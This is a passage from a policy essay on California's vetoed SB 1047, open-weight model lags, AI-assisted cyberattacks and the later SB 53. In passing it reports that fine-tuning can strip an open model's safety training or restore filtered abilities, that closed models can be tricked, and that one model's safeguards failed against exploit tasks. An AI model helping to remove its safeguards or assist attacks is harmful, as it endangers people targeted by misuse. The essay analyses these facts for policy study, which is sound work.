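Open-weight models have stayed fairly close to the frontier since the veto, though most of the leading ones are now Chinese. Raschka measured how many days each major open-weight release trailed closed models. He counted from the day a publicly available closed model first matched or beat the release's score on an index compiled by the testing firm Artificial Analysis to the day the release's weights became public.

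| Model | Weights published | Country | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | United States | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | China | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | China | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November 2026 | China | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | December 2026 | United States | 175 |

By 3 December 2026, Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. It scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2. Ergo, the best American open model, scored 323 and was 177 days behind, about three months further back than Kimi, the best Chinese one. Raschka noted that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, so the true gap could be larger.

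Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity, one of the fields SB 1047 was about. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public and eight to ten months on private ones. One likely explanation is that developers of open models train, deliberately or not, on material resembling the public tests. A lag of several months is tolerable for an academic who wants a strong model to study, but more of a problem for someone who wants to examine the latest systems before millions of people use them.

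The change in who publishes the weights is more striking. In Lambert's timeline of key open-weight models, all four releases between February and August 2026 are Chinese. The only American entry after Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and through August 2026 is gpt-oss.

### Why companies released or withheld their weights

SB 1047 never took effect, so it cannot explain why American companies fell behind in open releases. Lambert thinks money matters more. In *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (Interconnects, 2026), he called the long-term path of open models "more of an economics question rather than an ability one". A company that gives its weights away needs another source of revenue to pay for the next model. Safety testing has also played a part, since OpenAI's worst-case study contributed to its decision to release gpt-oss. Conditions can also change quickly. Mozilla reported in September 2026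 that within six weeks a major American laboratory had returned to open weights and Washington had debated and decided against a ban.

These events cannot show what would have happened under SB 1047. American companies could have released even less if Newsom had signed it, or about the same amount if their models stayed below the threshold and their release decisions were mainly commercial. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B while the bill was before the Assembly, but this is weak evidence about deterrence because the bill would not have covered a model of that size.

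In a letter of 7 August 2024, published by the House Science Committee Democrats, Lofgren warned Wiener that companies might not release models in California. She wrote that Meta had recently decided not to release its advanced multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in Europe because of the rules there. If she is right about Meta's motives, regulation can stop a release. But Meta could still release the models outside Europe, whereas Bengio and colleagues thought it absurd to expect large companies to withdraw from California, the world's fifth-largest economy.

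The committee's letter of 19 August gives a reason to doubt that the bill would have reduced researchers' access to models. The committee warned that people in other states could publish modified models that Californians would then download. It was concerned about weapons, but a researcher at Berkeley could have obtained weights the same way.

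## Would the bill have made AI less safe?

Howard claimed in the title of his April submission that the bill would "decrease safety", and Mozilla repeated the claim in August. Both believed that outsiders who can inspect a model find faults its maker has missed. Ng thought the bill could not improve safety because it regulated models, when the danger lay in how people used them. Howard also warned that Americans who could not get open models at home would turn to Chinese ones.

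### Openness as an aid to safety

Howard wrote that open development lets more experts find and fix safety problems, and that nearly all academic AI research, including safety research, depends on open source. In June, Howard added that safety groups inside OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had stressed the need for direct access to a model's weights and activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while running).

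In his example of Qwen, outsiders needed the weights to retrain the model, but not to discover its political slant. Leonard Lin documented the slant by asking the model questions. Lin used the same method to find that Amazon's models refused to provide information about important events in American history.

Auditors also cannot assess the risks of modifying a model by testing only its inputs and outputs, as UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, points out. In 2025, Wei and colleagues needed the weights of biological models to discover that fine-tuning could restore abilities the developers had tried to filter out. Outsiders had found a weakness in a safeguard, as Howard argued they could, but they could not repair the copies that other people had already downloaded.

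Howard noted that nearly every internet server runs on open software, as do banks and military control systems. When someone finds a flaw in that software, the people running it install the fix because the flaw endangers them. The comparison with AI models fails here because someone who wants a model's help with an attack has no reason to install a safer version.

A company could also show its weights to auditors without publishing them. This would suit a government institute better than a doctoral student, who would need the company's permission and might not get it for an unwelcome project. But much safety research uses models far too small for SB 1047 to have covered. The filtered-data study that EleutherAI took part in, for example, used models with 6.9 billion parameters.

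Howard's other safety argument was that concentrating control in a few large companies creates "single points of failure". If thousands of businesses depend on one company's model, a fault or break-in at that company affects them all. Mozilla also feared that the bill would further concentrate control of AI in a few firms. Neither gave an example or estimated the size of the risk. Open weights let a business keep running its model if the supplier fails. But thousands of businesses can also build on the same open model and inherit the same fault, and nobody can correct it for all of them at once.

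### Regulating models or uses

In *Blenders Versus Bombs*, Ng used an electric motor to illustrate the difference between a technology and its applications. Nobody can tell whether a blender is safe by examining its motor. A government can set standards for blenders and ban certain munitions without regulating motors. Ng argued that AI models, like motors, have far more beneficial uses than harmful ones.

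The comparison between a general AI model and a motor works well for ordinary products, such as medical software built on the model. It works less well for weapons, because a motor gives a bomb builder little that is not available elsewhere, while supporters of the bill feared that a model would supply expertise an attacker lacked. Counting uses does not settle the matter either, because a million useful applications may not outweigh one that kills thousands of people.

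Ng credited the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor with the idea that safety is a property of applications. Their essay gives a better argument for it than his motor analogy. *AI safety is not a model property* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2024) uses the example of phishing emails, which lure readers to a malicious website. The email may contain only an urgent deadline and a link. The malicious part is on the website, which the model writing the email never sees. To reliably refuse to write phishing emails, a model would have to refuse to write any emails, so scanners and lists of blocked addresses are better defences.

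They made the same argument about biological weapons. They wrote that information about pathogens is already on the internet, and that the hard steps are getting materials, growing cells without killing them or infecting oneself, and spreading the pathogen. Most questions a would-be attacker asked would be about ordinary biology.

Narayanan and Kapoor allowed exceptions to the claim in their title, including sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They also granted that closed models may have an advantage, because the company can review hundreds of queries from one account, recognise a pattern of misuse and suspend the user. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, argued that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules against either are unhelpful. The two positions are closer than their titles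 suggest. SB 1047 would have required developers to assess whether a model could materially enable a catastrophe, and the phishing example does not show that such an assessment is impossible.

Howard applied the same distinction when he proposed attaching duties only to deployed systems, including those a company used only internally. Developers could then test the whole product, monitor its inputs and outputs, and keep a person in charge. In his article of 17 June, Howard said this change would not harm safety.

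He also argued that the bill as written covered almost no large models. Its definition required something that infers how to generate outputs that "can influence physical or virtual environments", whereas a newly trained language model only predicts missing words. He thought the wording suited systems well. Two days later, Howard explained that it came from AB 2885, a bill to standardise the definition of AI in California law, whose drafters had drawn only on earlier definitions of systems.

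Howard made a more important admission in his second article, where he wrote that rules on systems "would not stop a bad actor from intentionally causing harm with the model" and would only stop well-meaning people from causing harm by accident. He described a choice between centralised control and wide access, which would give more power to good and bad users alike, and complained that no politician had faced that choice. This account is fairer than the assurance he had given two days earlier.

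### The supporters' case on catastrophic risk

Howard's admission was close to the supporters' main reply, which was that a person who intends to attack a power grid will not register as a deployer, install a monitor or submit to an audit. The attack is already a crime, and someone willing to commit it would also break a rule on deployment. Mowshowitz, in *Newsom vetoes SB 1047*, objected that restrictions on use come with "no way to enforce that on users". On this view, the law has to apply before release, while one identifiable company still controls the weights.

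Ng unintentionally helped this argument when he wrote that there was no known defence against fine-tuning that removes an open model's safety training. He took this as a reason not to demand guarantees from developers. A supporter of the bill could accept the same fact and conclude that developers should test a model as though it had no safety training, and keep the weights private if the result was dangerous enough. Which conclusion is right depends on how dangerous the model is. Ng added that people also trick closed models into giving harmful answers. That narrows the difference between open and closed models, though the owner of a closed model can still fix it or ban the user.

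In their August letter, Bengio, Hinton, Lessig and Russell warned that people could misuse AI to attack infrastructure or develop weapons, and that the danger would grow as companies built agents able to take significant actions without human direction. They thought some catastrophic risks could arrive "within years, rather than decades". They did not discuss open models. Current and former employees of AI companies had voiced similar fears, listing risks up to human extinction, in a statement that the California Assembly committee placed at the start of its June analysis.

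The professors compared AI with aircraft and medicines, which became safe through deliberate effort by both government and industry, and cited Boeing as a warning about self-regulation. They wrote that companies had already promised to take many of the bill's precautions but had "massive incentives" to break such promises. The comparison is a good argument against waiting for harm and then suing, because damages cannot undo mass casualties and a large enough harm may exceed what the company can pay.

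They also argued, less convincingly, that if the risks were science fiction, companies should not mind being accountable for them. Companies would have had to pay for tests, records and audits even if the danger was imaginary, and a company unsure how a jury would judge it might still have kept its weights private.

### Reliance on Chinese models

In June 2024 Howard listed Meta's Llama 3 70B and two Chinese models among the leading open models, and he considered the Chinese ones generally stronger. He argued that if California restricted Meta, Americans who wanted full access to a model's weights would increasingly have to use Chinese software. He also expected open development to leave California, and Republican states to make welcoming it a political cause.

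Americans came to rely on Chinese open models even though SB 1047 never became law. The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* describes a Chinese model from July 2026 that scored close to Western frontier models on popular benchmarks but lagged far behind in cybersecurity. Howard may still have been right that the bill would have sped up this shift. It applied to any developer doing business in California, wherever it was based, but the state's Attorney General would have found it much harder to collect a penalty from a company in Beijing than from Meta.

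Whether this reliance makes Americans less safe is a separate question. The US standards agency NIST published tests of the Chinese model Kimi K3 by its own AI centre and UK AISI. The model's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits (programs that take advantage of software flaws) or carry out offensive operations. But it was less capable than the best American models, reaching step 17 of 32 on average in a simulated attack on a corporate network, compared with their 28.5. Dolphin shows that users who have a Chinese model's weights can train out some of its political bias, which they could not do with a closed model.

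### Attackers and open models in 2026

On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" since September in attacks assisted by AI. The agency attributed attackers' lower costs largely to freely available hacking frameworks "combined with cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These frameworks, which security staff originally built to test their own defences, are programs that let an AI model carry out an attack step by step. One of them, Artex, was reportedly used in a breach at the European Commission.

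This is direct evidence that criminals use open models, and it weakens any claim that openness only helps defenders. It is less useful as evidence for SB 1047. The agency also named illegal resellers, who give attackers access to models without releasing any weights, and Martin does not say how many attacks used open models and how many used resellers. The NCSC found that the attackers exploited no new weaknesses and that good security practice, the kind of defence Narayanan and Kapoor favoured, would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A cheap open model also probably cost far less to train than the bill's $100 million minimum.

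Moonshot, the company behind Kimi, had also taken a precaution a month earlier. Maier (2026) explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the new model got steadily better at exploiting software flaws as the company extended its training. Moonshot traced the improvement to security material in the general training data and security exercises in the reinforcement learning. It removed both before publishing the weights but kept the ordinary programming tasks.

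The company then measured the effect with recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code the attacker chose. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives the scores for rival and earlier models.

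| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the removal | 90.5% |

The removal doubled the model's failures, from 9.5% to 19% of the tasks, but cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement over Kimi K3. The experiment shows that a developer can weaken a dangerous skill before release, but the skill can largely survive because much of it seems to come from general programming ability. An attacker could also download DeepSeek's model, which scored higher, or fine-tune Kimi on the missing material.

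Moonshot said it aimed not to release weights "that would extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability" (Baptista, 2026, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*). In 2024, Narayanan and Kapoor had recommended a similar test based on marginal risk, which is how much danger a release adds to what people can already do. They had found that risk low for open models that detect software flaws. But every developer can pass the test by staying just behind someone else. Kimi went from solving a third of these cybersecurity tasks to solving four-fifths in little more than three months, and Moonshot's rule allowed this because closed models were ahead.

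Defenders can download the same weights as attackers. Moonshot argued that open models help organisations inspect old software that seldom gets a security review. That is plausible, but according to Martin, David Chismon of the NCSC expected AI to help attackers more than defenders in the short term, because autonomous defences were not yet mature enough to rely on.

### The veto and the expert report

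Newsom's reasons for the veto only partly matched the open-source campaign's. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Newsom, 2024), he never mentions open source, open models or harm to academic research. But he criticizes the bill for ignoring whether a system operated in a high-risk environment, made critical decisions or used sensitive data, which is close to what Ng and Howard had argued.

By contrast, Newsom's other main objection was that regulating only the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised ones might prove equally or more dangerous. A law that met this objection could have covered many more open models than SB 1047. Newsom also agreed with Wiener that California could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. In *A Victory for Innovation and Open Source*, Ng quoted Newsom's call for an evidence-based approach but not that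 agreement, and attributed laws like SB 1047 to "science fiction".

Newsom enlisted a group of experts on the day of the veto, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Li was one of the group's leaders. Its final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), came out the following June. The report's authors include Joseph Gonzalez, one of the first signatories of the veto letter, and Dawn Song, whose research roadmap Ng had praised after the veto.

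Loring, in *California AI policy report outlines proposed comprehensive regulatory framework*, summarises the experts' approach as "trust but verify". They recommended transparency, adverse event reporting, and thresholds that adapt as the technology changes. They received more than a hundred comments on their draft. Most favoured more transparency and independent oversight, but industry commenters warned against discouraging open-source development, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California’s new roadmap for frontier AI policy*.

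### SB 53

Wiener amended his next AI bill, SB 53, to follow the report's recommendations, and Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026, it has required developers of large models to publish information about each new model and report serious safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. The biggest developers must also publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law also protects employees who report dangers, a provision that Bengio and colleagues had strongly endorsed in SB 1047.

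| | SB 1047, final text | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10^26 operations and $100 million | Over 10^26 operations, with the main duties only for developers whose revenue exceeds $500 million |
| Central duty | Reasonable care to prevent critical harm | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Release despite an unreasonable risk | Forbidden | No direct ban |
| Shutdown | Required for models the developer controlled | Not required |
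| Outside audits | Yearly from 2026 | Not required |
| Maximum civil penalty | 10% of the cost of training computation, or 30% for a repeat violation | $1 million per violation |

SB 53 did not adopt the principle that the law should regulate uses rather than models. It kept the computing threshold, although Newsom had objected to classifying models by size. It also defines "deploy" to include making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing weights counts as deployment. Howard had wanted the law to distinguish publishing weights from deployment.

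SB 53's approach is still closer to what several opponents had requested. In his April submission, Howard asked the state to promote transparency, and in his letter after the veto, Ng called for more transparency about AI models. Under SB 53, a company can publish the weights of a large model without first showing that every later version will be safe. But it must keep its own promises. If its framework rules out releasing a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, releasing one would violate the law.
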